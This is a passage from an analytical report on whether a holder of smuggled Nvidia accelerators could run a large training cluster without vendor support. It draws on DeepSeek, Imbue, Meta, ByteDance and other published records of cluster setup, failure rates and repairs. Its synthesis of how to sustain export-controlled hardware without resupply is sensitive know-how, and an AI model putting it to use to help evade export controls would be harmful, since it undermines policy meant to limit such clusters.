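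Those links matter when the accelerators average their gradients. Nvidia's communication software moved only 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes per second between DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek consulted engineers at Nvidia and at AMD, which made the servers' main processors. They found that these processors lacked a feature that speeds up transfers between accelerators and network cards.

DeepSeek then wrote its own program, HFReduce, to avoid the slow route. Each accelerator copies its gradient into the server's ordinary memory, where the main processors add the eight gradients together. The servers exchange only these sums, and each server copies the result back to its accelerators. Each gradient crosses the PCIe slot once in each direction, compared with about twice with Nvidia's method. On the same hardware, HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second.

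The new limit was the server's memory. Each byte of gradient causes about 24 bytes of reading and writing there, and the memory handles about 320 gigabytes per second, so HFReduce could never exceed

320 / 24 ≈ 13.3 gigabytes per second.

The real speed was lower, partly because two of the eight cards shared one connection to the processor.

With this software, the cluster trained small language models efficiently. When DeepSeek went from 64 to 512 accelerators, the time per step for a 13-billion-parameter model fell from 64.1 to 9.7 seconds. Eight times the hardware gave 6.6 times the speed, an efficiency of 82 percent, although An and colleagues report 91 percent. A 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model kept 93 percent efficiency on 320 accelerators but only 76 percent on 640. These tests used a small part of the cluster, so they don't show that 10,000 such cards could train one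 very large model.

DeepSeek later moved back towards the standard design. When it turned to large language models, it added NVLink bridges between pairs of cards, which made tensor parallelism practical and raised the speed of HFReduce to more than 10 gigabytes per second. It planned to use one network card per accelerator in its next servers, as Nvidia does in its own machines. The cheap design depended on several dozen in-house developers, who wrote HFReduce, the scheduling software and a file system that could save a checkpoint in a few seconds.

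### A model designed around slower links

DeepSeek-V3 ran on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800's NVLink runs at 400 gigabytes per second (200 in each direction) instead of 900. This would moderately slow the training of a model like Llama 3 405B. The tensor-parallel traffic in Meta's run would have taken 1.2 seconds per step instead of 0.5, lengthening each 6-second step by about a tenth.

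DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the team saved enough memory to make it unnecessary, for example by recomputing some activations and storing others in 8-bit precision.

The model's experts, the parts of a layer that each process only some of the tokens, caused heavier traffic. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts in each such layer over 64 accelerators in eight servers. Each token goes to eight experts, which in the worst case would be on eight servers, so DeepSeek designed the model to choose experts on no more than four servers for each token. The network carries one copy of the token to each of those servers, and NVLink passes it on to the right accelerators. This halves the worst-case network traffic.

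Even so, communication would have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs the forward pass for one piece of text with the backward pass for another, so that an accelerator can calculate for one while data for the other is travelling. This required 20 of each accelerator's 132 processing units to handle communication instead of training.

Each accelerator sustained between 385 and 432 trillion operations per second, depending on how the operations are counted. That is close to the 400 trillion in Meta's run, but the comparison makes DeepSeek look more efficient than it was. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit precision, which is in theory twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic Meta used.

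DeepSeek also designed a network that needs fewer switches. It connected each of a server's eight accelerators to a separate two-layer network, and traffic crosses between these networks inside the servers. By Zhao and colleagues' count, this design could join 16,384 accelerators with 768 switches, compared with 1,280 in Nvidia's three-layer reference design. On 2,048 accelerators, it trained DeepSeek-V3 as fast as a conventional network did. DeepSeek installed only slightly more than 2,000 accelerators "due to policy and regulatory constraints", so a shortage of chips limited the cluster's size before the network did.

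An operator of smuggled H100 servers would need fewer of these adaptations than DeepSeek did with its legal chips, because the servers have full-speed NVLink. The operator may still lack engineers to write such software, but DeepSeek has published part of it, including its code for mixture-of-experts communication.

### Bringing up 4,000 H100s from bare machines

*From bare metal to a 70B model*, first published in 2024 by the American AI company Imbue, describes the more ordinary work of making new machines function as a cluster. Imbue had 4,088 H100s in 511 Dell servers, with 320 switches and more than 12,000 connections. Although this was standard equipment and Imbue could ask its suppliers for help, it found faults at every stage.

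About 10 percent of the servers failed to start. The causes included wrongly connected cables, broken power supplies, bad drives, missing internal wires, and accelerators that the server did not detect. Many that did start could not run a real training job. Technicians fixed most accelerator errors by sliding the 200-pound server out of its rack, removing the accelerators and putting them back. In about a quarter of the servers, they also had to reseat internal cables, which were fragile and probably came loose whenever someone worked on the accelerators.

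The wiring plan for the network's top layer was wrong, so Imbue had eight separate networks with no path between them. After technicians rewired it, almost every switch port reported excessive heat, because gaps in the racks let hot air flow back to the front. Other links repeatedly failed and recovered, but only under load. Imbue wrote a program to send as much data as possible through every port at once, then disabled or repaired the ports that failed.

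At Imbue's rates, someone with 128 new servers should expect about 13 that don't start and 32 with loose internal cables. Smuggled servers could easily be worse. If dealers took DeepSeek's servers apart and rebuilt them in China, as The Information and The Decoder reported, they disturbed the same kinds of cables and cards that gave Imbue trouble. But a patient technician can fix most of these faults without new parts.

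Imbue says only that the whole project, including training a 70-billion-parameter model, took "a few months". While the network was still unreliable, Imbue ran jobs on whichever 100 to 200 servers were working and gradually enlarged the set of machines it trusted. For a holder with two years, a few months of setup would be a significant delay but would leave most of that time for training.

The suppliers' help is harder to discount. Dell retested faulty servers and supplied firmware, the built-in software that controls a component, to fix drives that froze a whole machine, false temperature readings, and processors stuck at low speed. It also wrote a test, which Imbue was not free to publish, for the internal connections. Data-centre staff cleaned ports and helped diagnose the overheating. Imbue had a small team and credits its partners with making the cluster possible.

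### Unfamiliar hardware and recurring faults

The H100 is a mature product, and many operators know its common faults. *SIGMA* (2025), by a team at Microsoft Research, describes a harder case, in which the accelerators were new, of an undisclosed make, and had faults that nobody had yet documented. During the first weeks, a cluster of more than 1,600 accelerators averaged 5.5 disruptions a day. In some of them, the job hung without a useful error message.

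Between March and July 2025, effective use of the cluster rose from 12 to 94 percent. Much of the initial gap came from idle accelerators. In March, 86 percent of the accelerators were already available, but most of them had no job running. Availability rose less, to about 98 percent. Faster recovery from failures is clearer evidence of what the team learned. In March, operators restarted failed jobs by hand, which took 2.5 hours on average, and by July software did this in about 10 minutes.

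The software tested every server before giving it work and compared servers during a job to find any that behaved differently. For unknown faults, language models examined the measurements, proposed a cause and wrote a rule to catch the same fault next time. An operator without access to vendor engineers could use the same approach to find faulty machines, but would still need spares to replace broken parts.

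The accelerators' software also made arithmetic errors, which the Microsoft team found by running the same calculations on established hardware. One error in a gradient calculation took four days to trace. A holder of smuggled chips who adds new Chinese accelerators could face similar problems, but could check their results against the Nvidia chips. After 12 weeks of tuning, the team reached 21 percent of the accelerators' peak speed, about half the share Meta achieved on H100s. It trained a 200-billion-parameter model on 2,048 of the accelerators.

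Microsoft still had outside support, however. *SIGMA* relied on the vendor's software libraries, and server repair times depended on outside servicing schedules. The team's figure of five hours to return a server to work is based on having a healthy replacement ready.

The Chinese phone maker vivo faced a more familiar problem. In the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), its engineers say they cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 to 0.1 percent by tackling faults that kept coming back, such as memory errors and invalid results. They don't define the rate, but another figure in the report helps to interpret it. A training job on 2,048 accelerators, or 256 servers of the usual type, ran for 139 hours without interruption. If 0.1 percent of servers failed each day and every failure stopped the job, we would expect

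256 × 0.001 × 5.8 days ≈ 1.5 failures,

and a job would have about a 23 percent chance of avoiding them all. If 0.1 percent of accelerators failed each day, we would expect 12 failures, and an uninterrupted run would be almost impossible. The rate therefore probably refers to servers. On that reading, vivo went from about five failures a day in a cluster of this size to one every four days.

Part of vivo's method would be hard to sustain without resupply. Its engineers found that servers that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so they excluded them from large jobs. Imbue also found that a few bad machines caused a large share of the problems, and recommends having 10 to 20 percent more machines than a run needs. Someone who can't buy replacements has to take those spares from the original stock, and may eventually have to use the unreliable machines too.

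### What vendor support supplies

These accounts show fairly clearly which jobs the customers did themselves and which they left to the makers.

| Type of support | What customers did | What the maker or supplier did |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Checked versions, installed updates | Wrote the fixes |
| Drivers | Returned to an older version when a new one caused faults | Wrote and corrected the driver |
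| Diagnostics | Wrote tests for accelerators, memory, storage and links | Supplied special tests for a few faults |
| Replacement parts | Kept spare servers, removed faulty ones from use | Supplied new parts, took back broken cards |
| Field engineers | Isolated faults, rewired networks, wrote workarounds | Repaired servers, helped find obscure causes |

A customer can't easily write new firmware or drivers, but the need for them falls once a cluster works. Most of Imbue's firmware fixes dealt with faults that appeared during setup. Later updates sometimes caused problems, and upgrading only half the cluster could disrupt management of the whole network. A holder who runs the same kind of job on the same machines for two years can keep using a working version without updating it. The danger is greatest at the start, especially with a new type of server whose early faults the maker has not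 yet fixed.

Diagnostics are the easiest part to reproduce. DeepSeek's software checks every server each week, testing each byte of accelerator memory and running large calculations that would expose a faulty chip. Imbue has published most of its own checks. The remaining gap is errors that the hardware doesn't report. An and colleagues found wrong calculations and memory errors that escaped the built-in checks and could ruin a training run. Zhao and colleagues later asked chip makers to give customers better tools for finding such errors, which suggests that DeepSeek's tests were not enough.

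A capable team can also do most of the work of field engineers. DeepSeek asked AMD and Nvidia why its network was slow, then wrote the solution itself. The answer saved time, but DeepSeek's engineers could have tried a different route for the data without it.

Replacement accelerators are the exception. Even DeepSeek, with its in-house expertise, sent cards back. An and colleagues say that one type of fault, in a small control processor on the accelerator, requires engineers to run the maker's field diagnostic, and that most of the affected cards then need replacing.

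### Who else makes the network parts

The cluster network is much easier to replace than the accelerators because many companies make its parts. Chinese companies are especially strong in optical transceivers. TrendForce estimates that they have about 56 percent of the world's contract manufacturing capacity in 2026, and Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) puts their share of units sold at nearly two-thirds.

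Even a large cluster would need only a small part of this output. According to Caixin Global (2026), manufacturers shipped more than 20 million transceivers of 400 gigabits or faster in 2024. A full-bandwidth network for 16,384 accelerators has about 98,000 cable ends, and fitting a transceiver to each would have taken about half a percent of those shipments. The two largest Chinese makers sell over 90 percent of their output abroad, so the government would have plenty to redirect in an emergency.

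The leading Chinese makers of these modules buy signal-processing chips from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, and many of their lasers from American and Japanese suppliers, according to Counterpoint Research. Caixin Global reports that Beijing wants domestic suppliers to provide 45 percent of one high-end type of laser chip by 2028, but that Chinese firms are still far behind in advanced signal processors. A complete cutoff of these foreign parts would therefore hurt the Chinese industry's production of its fastest modules, but it would have little effect on a single hidden cluster, which could use existing stocks or slower modules.

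The main choice of switch is between InfiniBand and Ethernet. Nvidia makes nearly all InfiniBand equipment, and DeepSeek and Imbue both used it. Many companies make Ethernet switches, including Huawei and H3C in China, though many of the fastest ones contain Broadcom chips. Zhao and colleagues measured delays of 3.6 to 5.6 microseconds on Ethernet and 2.8 to 3.7 on InfiniBand. Ethernet was cheaper, and its switches often had twice as many ports, but its default method of choosing paths caused severe congestion. A skilled team can manage the congestion, as Meta did when it trained Llama 3 405B over Ethernet, though this took a good deal of work.

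Only Nvidia makes the NVLink switch chips that connect the eight H100s inside a server, so if one fails, the operator has to salvage another from a broken server or use slower connections.

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 is a complete system that joins 384 of the company's Ascend accelerators over a Huawei network. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) covers running finished models, so it provides little evidence of how well the system trains new ones. An H100 could not be plugged into the system as a replacement part. The system matters indirectly for a smuggled cluster, because a country that can design one has engineers who understand large AI networks. That country can also use domestic accelerators for some of the work and save its Nvidia chips for training.

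A Chinese state project could therefore replace nearly everything outside the Nvidia servers and recruit people who have run clusters of thousands of accelerators. A state without such an industry would have to import its network equipment. It could stockpile enough before a cutoff, since transceivers and switches are much less scarce than accelerators, but finding experienced staff might take longer.

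A small group with 16 H100s would need almost nothing from network suppliers, because it can connect its two servers directly and one competent engineer can test them by hand. But 10 percent of Imbue's servers failed to start. At that rate, the chance that both of the group's servers work at first is 81 percent, and the group has no third server to use for parts. A private company with 128 servers could tolerate more faults. Its main difficulty would be staff, because Imbue's small team needed its suppliers' technicians on call to manage four times as many servers.

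## How often large training clusters are interrupted: operating records

A cluster of 1,024 accelerators would probably stop once every one to six days, judging by records published since 2025 for Nvidia hardware. At the same rates, a cluster of 16,384 would stop every two to eight hours. Most of these stops would slow a smuggled cluster without ending its run. However, the operators of the recorded clusters could replace bad machines, which someone running a smuggled cluster without resupply can't do.

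### Meta's Llama 3 run

The most detailed breakdown of causes comes from Meta, although it dates from 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s, during which the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, mostly for maintenance such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, which gives

419 / (16,384 × 54/365) ≈ 0.173 interruptions per accelerator-year,

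or one every 3.1 hours for the whole cluster. Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, put the interval at 2.78 hours, which matches the total of 466 and so includes the planned stops.

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty accelerator | 148 | 35.3% |
| Accelerator's HBM | 72 | 17.2% |
| Other accelerator faults | 48 | 11.5% |
| Software | 56 | 13.4% |
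| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Other server parts | 21 | 5.0% |
| Unexplained communication timeouts | 7 | 1.7% |

Meta's paper attributes 30.1 percent of interruptions to faulty accelerators, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3 percent. The same error affects its total for all accelerator faults, which it gives as 58.7 percent, though the counts add up to 268, or 64 percent.

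Accelerator faults alone therefore stopped the job 0.11 times per accelerator-year. Faulty accelerators and HBM together come to 9 percent a year, which is probably where the 9 percent annual failure rate attributed to Meta comes from. But that figure counts interruptions, and Meta doesn't say how many accelerators it had to replace.

Only three of the interruptions needed significant manual work. Software handled the rest, and the cluster spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. These figures are a poor measure of repair work, because software can restart a job on other servers while technicians deal with the broken one. Meta's cluster had 24,000 accelerators, so other servers may well have been available.

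### Older and newer records

Meta has published two other records, both for the older A100. Its 2022 paper on the language model OPT-175B describes about two months of training on 992 A100s. Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 automatic ones. The job used 124 servers at a time, and Meta swapped out more than 100 over the two months. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months on two research clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, with 24,000 A100s in total.

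*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) counts the errors logged over 855 days by 848 of the accelerators in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The count covers individual errors rather than stopped jobs. The accelerators were A100s and A40s; the A40 is less powerful and has no HBM.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two long training jobs on 9,600 Hopper accelerators. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 63 servers, each with eight B200s, that a group of companies used in late 2025 to train a 102-billion-parameter model. Lablup, a Korean company, supplied the cluster's management software. Microsoft's *SIGMA* cluster, which uses unfamiliar accelerators, is a useful contrast.

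| Cluster | Accelerators | Period | What counted as an event | Events | Rate per accelerator-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Historical (before 2025)** | | | | | |
| OPT-175B | 992 A100 | about 2 months, 2021–22 | restarts after hardware failures | about 105 | 0.6 |
| Delta | 848 A40 and A100 | 855 days, 2022–24 | errors logged by accelerators | 63,253 | 32 |
| RSC-1 | 16,000 A100 | 11 months, 2023–24 | hardware-related failures of jobs on more than 128 accelerators | 6.50 per 1,000 server-days | 0.30 |
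| RSC-2 | 8,000 A100 | 11 months, 2023–24 | same as RSC-1 | 2.34 per 1,000 server-days | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | 54 days, 2024 | unexpected interruptions | 419 | 0.173 |
| **Newer** | | | | | |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 Hopper | 3 months, published 2025 | unplanned incidents that led to removing machines or reverting code | 155 | 0.06 |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 Hopper | 1 month, published 2025 | same as dense model | 94 | 0.12 |
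| *SIGMA* | over 1,600, make undisclosed | first weeks, 2025 | disruptions | 5.5 per day | about 1.2 |
| Lablup | 480 B200 | 1,294 hours, 2025 | runs that ended abnormally | 23 | 0.32 |

The newer rates for Nvidia accelerators range from 0.06 to 0.32 interruptions per accelerator per year, with Llama 3's rate in the middle. The highest rate comes from only 23 events, so chance alone could have moved it by about 40 percent in either direction. Operators also ended some of those runs deliberately. Lablup separately counted 17 failure events in 55 days on all 504 accelerators, which gives a rate of 0.22.

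Recovering from an interruption also takes time. In Lablup's cluster, each interruption destroyed about an hour of work on average, and the median downtime was 3.3 hours when people restarted the job by hand. With the same losses per interruption, a 1,024-accelerator cluster would lose about 8 percent of its time at Meta's interruption rate and 14 percent at the B200 rate. Automated recovery can greatly reduce this loss. Wan and colleagues report up to 97 percent productive time over their three-month job.

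None of these rates can safely be applied to rack-scale systems, because Lablup's B200s were in ordinary eight-accelerator servers. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists GB200 unreliability and backplane downtime among its main subjects. The backplane carries the NVLink connections between the rack's 72 accelerators, so a fault there could disable much more than one server. Kokolis and colleagues had already warned that the GB200 would change the unit of repair from a server to a rack. Someone with a single rack, such as the one in Shanghai, would have no other rack to use during repairs.

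### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation comes from what each operator counted. Delta's rate is nearly 200 times that of Llama 3, but Delta counted errors whether or not they stopped a job. One faulty accelerator produced almost all of the 38,905 errors in Delta's largest category. ByteDance's figures leave out failures that a simple restart fixed, so its true rates are probably somewhat higher than those in the table. Restarts fixed 23 percent of failures in a wider set of 19 large jobs at the company.

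Failure rates also differ between similar clusters, even when failure is defined the same way. RSC-1 and RSC-2 had the same design and the same type of accelerator, but RSC-1 failed nearly three times as often, and Meta replaced its accelerators about three times as often. RSC-1 trained large language models, whereas RSC-2 mostly handled vision research, and Kokolis and colleagues suggest that RSC-1's work was harder on the hardware. A smuggled cluster built to train language models would probably have a failure rate closer to RSC-1's.

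Even within RSC-1, the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, or from 0.11 to 0.80 per accelerator-year. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023. In spring 2024 a new health check began removing servers with storage problems, and that summer a few servers with bad network links raised the rate. Because the rate varied this much on the same hardware, these records can't show whether newer accelerators are more or less reliable overall.

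Some of these rates are probably too high for a mature cluster because they include early-life faults. On Delta, most of the severe memory errors occurred during initial testing and came from a few accelerators, which staff then probably replaced. The high rate in *SIGMA* also comes from the first weeks of operation. Someone with smuggled servers would face these early faults too, and couldn't return the defective servers.

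Wear could raise the rate again later, but most of these records are too short to show it. Wan and colleagues noticed more failures and slowdowns late in their training jobs and partly blamed the long running time. They had also just introduced new code for training on long texts, which caused several failures by itself.

The published records probably look better than typical experience, because companies tend to describe clusters that trained a successful model or software that they want to promote. Wan and colleagues present ByteDance's own recovery system, and Lablup sells the software whose automatic restarts it evaluates. A new operator without such tools should expect interruption rates closer to the upper end of the range, at least in the first months.

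### What repair does to the numbers

All of these clusters had staff who removed or replaced bad machines, which kept the interruption rate down. Kokolis and colleagues looked for "lemon" servers, which pass routine checks but repeatedly cause jobs to fail. They found 16 in RSC-2 and 24 in RSC-1, where lemons made up about 1.2 percent of servers but affected 13 percent of daily jobs. After Meta began removing lemons, the share of large jobs that failed fell from 14 to 4 percent.

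Problems were also concentrated in a few servers in Lablup's cluster. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all the times a server was absent from a large training job, often because operators had deliberately assigned them small jobs instead.

At RSC-1's rate, a cluster of 128 servers would contain one or two lemons, and leaving them out would reduce capacity only slightly at first. ByteDance keeps enough machines on standby to cover 99 percent of expected simultaneous failures, which means two for a job on 128 machines. But it refills this reserve whenever a job takes a machine from it. An operator who couldn't get replacements could start with the same two spares and run out within weeks if many faults needed new parts.

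Even a repaired server can stay out of use for unexpected reasons. One job on Lablup's cluster needed 60 servers and started with only three spares. After one hardware replacement, nobody renewed the accelerator licences, so the server couldn't rejoin, and the job failed to restart for hours.

### Faults inside the accelerator

Many accelerator faults need no new parts. Nvidia's driver labels each error with a code, and Lablup groups the codes by the usual remedy. Some errors require only restarting the program, while others require resetting the accelerator or rebooting the server. The cluster had two complete accelerator dropouts, in which the server loses contact with the chip, and both are in the group that needs a reboot.

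Illegal memory access errors can result from broken HBM or from a programming mistake. ByteDance's largest jobs had 62 such incidents in one month, and Wan and colleagues traced 41 to user code and 21 to the infrastructure. Across all 778,135 training jobs on the company's platform in three months, 17 percent of recorded incidents were manual restarts to change code or data. Someone who runs one stable program for two years would avoid many of these stops.

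HBM faults are more serious because the memory can't be replaced separately from the accelerator. When a row of memory goes bad, the accelerator can substitute a spare row. A second mechanism ends the affected program and stops using the faulty part of the memory. On Delta, these two mechanisms kept the accelerator working after 71 percent of uncorrectable memory errors. But the spare rows can run out. Lablup reports that Nvidia's threshold for replacing an accelerator is eight row substitutions for uncorrectable errors in one bank of memory.

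Other damage can accumulate without stopping a job. One of Lablup's B200s replaced 254 rows of memory in about 55 days without reporting a serious error. Most of these replacements came after a sudden increase in late October. In November the server could no longer detect the accelerator, and the operators replaced it. A holder of smuggled chips who tracked counts of replaced rows might know which accelerators to distrust, but would have no replacement to install.

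The H100 seems to have more memory errors than the A100. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in a later version of the Delta study under the same title, found that memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per H100 as per A100. Much of the difference could be due to memory size. Delta's H100s have 96 gigabytes each and its A100s have 40, so the H100s had only about a third more errors per gigabyte. The H100s were also in early deployment and lightly used for much of the study, so the comparison is a less reliable guide to years of hard training.

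The accelerator's control processor, called the GPU System Processor, is another weak point. It caused 17 of the interruptions to Llama 3's training. On Delta, it had 2,136 errors, and nearly all of them left the accelerator unusable until staff reset it or rebooted the server. One recovery took 23 hours, mostly because staff had to wait for other jobs on the server to finish. On Meta's research clusters, a software change caused a surge in these errors, and a driver patch ended it.

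### Links and switches

Network parts fail less often than accelerators. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites Alibaba's finding that 0.057 percent of the links between servers and first-level switches fail each month. Alibaba also reported critical errors in 0.051 percent of first-level switches each month. A full-bandwidth network for 1,024 accelerators has 1,024 such links and 32 such switches. At these rates, it would lose a link about every seven weeks and a switch about every five years.

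At Alibaba's failure rate, a cluster of 16,384 accelerators would have about 17 link failures in 54 days. Meta recorded 35 interruptions from switches and cables while training Llama 3, but its count includes every level of the network, so the two records agree fairly well.

The thinner network for 128 servers, with one link per server and six switches, has fewer parts to fail. It would lose a server link about once every 14 months. But each of its four first-level switches connects 32 servers, so losing one would cut off a quarter of the cluster. At Alibaba's failure rate, the chance of this happening at least once in two years is about 5 percent. One spare switch would be enough for most holders.

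Some warnings about large clusters assume that links fail far more often than Alibaba's do. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would fail within half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average. An average life of five years means that 20 percent of links fail every year, about 30 times Alibaba's rate.

Optical transceivers can also flap, meaning that a link goes down and soon recovers. Borrill reproduces an industry projection that assumes one permanent failure per transceiver every 10 million hours and one flap every 300,000 hours. If every link in the 1,024-accelerator network were optical, its 4,096 transceivers would produce a flap every three days and a permanent failure every 100 days. These rates are weaker evidence than Alibaba's because they are planning assumptions from a presentation slide rather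 than measurements, and because Borrill promotes a competing network design.

Operators can prevent many brief link failures, or flaps, from stopping a job. ByteDance's software waits for repeated alerts, for example two within five minutes, before it removes a machine, because links and switches often recover by themselves. Meta's research clusters use adaptive routing, in which switches send data around congested or faulty links. Kokolis and colleagues introduced link errors in a test with 512 accelerators and found that adaptive routing preserved much more of the bandwidth. During the setup of RSC-1, one of these clusters, bad links had reduced its bandwidth by 50 to 75 percent before the network was working properly.

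### Power supplies, fans and host machines

Faults in the rest of the server are less common and usually easier to repair. During Llama 3's training, network cards caused seven interruptions, power supplies and solid-state drives caused three each, and main processors and ordinary memory caused two each. The chassis and expansion boards brought the total to 21, or about 0.07 per server-year. At that rate, a cluster of 128 servers would have about nine such interruptions a year.

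The number of broken parts may well be higher, because many servers keep running after losing one power supply. Kokolis and colleagues also studied "lemon" servers, which fail repeatedly, and traced 28 percent of them to accelerators, 21 percent to ordinary memory and 15 percent to PCIe connections. Power supplies accounted for 5 percent, and main processors and optics for under 3 percent each. Ordinary memory was a frequent cause of lemon servers, although it rarely interrupted Llama 3's training. A holder could buy replacement memory from general computer suppliers or salvage it from a broken server.

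Meta's breakdown of interruptions has no separate category for fans. A failed fan could show up as overheating, which ByteDance checks for by measuring accelerator temperatures every ten seconds. Six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training came from temperature sensors or the material that carries heat away from the chip. Without a trained technician, that material is harder to fix than a fan because reaching it requires taking apart the accelerator's cooling assembly.

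Problems with the building or shared equipment can stop every server at once. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, or about one every three and a half months. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance, one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply, and none from an accelerator.

### Parts that work too slowly

A slow part can slow training more than a failed one can set it back, because synchronous training continues at the slow part's speed without any error message. In Lablup's cluster, operators kept two of the three most frequently excluded servers out of large jobs because the servers' training speed had dropped. They had noticed the drop only by comparing the speeds of successive runs.

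Some slowdowns come from a connection that drops to a lower speed. According to Borrill, a PCIe link that fails to adjust to a weak signal can fall back to the oldest version of the standard, which is 12.8 times slower than the version in H100 servers. The server still reports a working connection, so an operator has to check the link's speed regularly to find the fault.

Ferrero and colleagues simulated a network of 16 accelerators and slowed one accelerator's link by 50, 75 and 88 percent. With the usual fixed plan for exchanging data, the whole group slowed to the pace of that link. A new plan that sent less data over the slow link made the exchange up to seven times faster. The researchers cite evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, while those from faulty hardware can last much longer.

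Slowdowns seem to be common in large clusters, though estimates of their size differ. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators in which 59 percent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 accelerators had slow machines or links, which delayed the jobs by 35 percent on average. Another study found that slowdowns affected 42.5 percent of jobs and wasted 10 percent of accelerator time. It attributed most of the waste to software problems, such as dividing the model unevenly, which a holder of smuggled chips could fix without new parts.

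ByteDance's software looks for slow machines by taking a snapshot of what the training program is doing on each one every ten seconds. It compares the snapshots and flags the group of machines with the most unusual results. After five rounds, it removes the group with the most flags, even if only one or two machines in it are faulty. In the 9,600-accelerator jobs, this could mean removing eight servers at once and testing them later.

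That method suits an operator with plenty of spares. In the 1,024-accelerator example, each of the eight copies of the model runs on 16 servers. If the holder removed a slow server and had no spare, that copy would be incomplete, and the cluster would lose an eighth of its speed until engineers divided the model differently. The holder might do better to keep a server that is only slightly slow. If the server halved the speed of the whole job, running only seven copies would clearly be better.

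### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption is a wrong calculation that the hardware doesn't report. An accelerator with a slight defect may add or multiply incorrectly only for certain numbers or at certain temperatures. Training averages its wrong gradient with those from other accelerators, so all copies of the model receive the same error, and comparing the copies afterwards can't reveal which accelerator caused it.

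A large error may make the training loss jump or turn into an invalid number, which stops the run. A small one can go unnoticed because training tolerates some noise. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent corruption, or one every nine days. At the same rate per accelerator, a 1,024-accelerator cluster would have about five such interruptions in two years, not counting undetected errors. Kokolis and colleagues say that users of Meta's research clusters rarely complained about such errors, but complaints would not include errors that users didn't notice.

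Nvidia's diagnostic program can help find the defective accelerator, but Wan and colleagues found that it caught only 70 percent of such faults in ByteDance's clusters. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the bad machines, because the error appeared only intermittently and with one type of data. The diagnostic itself once slowed a job by removing a limit on the accelerators' clock speed.

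ByteDance therefore built its own tests. In the first, every server runs one training step on a small model with the same parameters and the same input, and software compares the results bit by bit. A server whose result differs is probably faulty. If all the results match, the operators restart the job and, if necessary, go back to an older version of the code.

If the error persists, the software runs a smaller version of the real job on separate groups of machines. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The first round groups them in consecutive fours, and the error appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. The second round groups them by their remainder after division by six, and the error appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so the software identifies it as the faulty one. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty,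 which Wan and colleagues say is the usual case.

The same method would work less precisely on the 128-server cluster, because each copy of the model needs 16 servers. With eight groups of 16 in each round, it would narrow the fault to two servers. Finding the faulty one would then take one more test, but finding the faulty accelerator among its eight could take longer.

An isolated holder could reproduce all of this in software, but doing so would require good engineers and leave machines idle for some of the time. Without Nvidia's diagnostics and the staff who interpret them, the holder would probably have more trouble deciding whether a suspect accelerator was safe to use again. ByteDance needed several days of stress testing to confirm that two machines had defective processor cores. Standby machines had already replaced them, so ByteDance could keep them out of service during the tests.

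## How much hardware is lost for good: lifetimes, replacement and repair

A cluster that gets no replacements probably loses 1 to 9 percent of its accelerators for good each year, most plausibly about 3 percent. The range is wide because operators usually publish how often training stopped, not how many accelerators they discarded. The best replacement records come from older supercomputers, and the replacement rates of two of those differ about tenfold even though both used the same model of chip.

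### Where the 9 percent claim comes from

David Bader, a professor of data science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, estimates that about 9 percent of GPUs fail each year, compared with roughly 5 percent of ordinary processors. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?*, an article on his website, repeats the figure without giving a source. Faulty accelerators and HBM interrupted Llama 3's training at nearly the same rate, 220 times in 54 days, or 0.091 times per accelerator per year.

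If that is where the claim comes from, it counts every interruption as a dead accelerator, which is too pessimistic in one way and too optimistic in another.

Counting every fault as a lost accelerator is too pessimistic because a restart or a reset clears many faults. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting failed training jobs, cites a study of 256 accelerators in which restarting the training programs fixed 73 percent of failures, compared with 23 percent in ByteDance's large jobs. Both figures include software failures, so neither applies directly to Meta's 220 interruptions. Cui and colleagues describe a memory fault on the Delta supercomputer that lasted 17 days during testing because nobody had noticed that the accelerator needed a reset.

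One bad machine can also stop a job many times. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta training job on about 32,000 accelerators. Invalid numbers and silent data corruption interrupted the job 37 times, and engineers traced all of these interruptions to seven servers.

The claim is too optimistic in that operators often remove a suspect accelerator before it can stop a job. Faulty accelerators were once the main cause of interruptions at Meta, but they fell to fourth place partly because of "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". An isolated accelerator no longer adds to the count of interruptions, even if it never works again.

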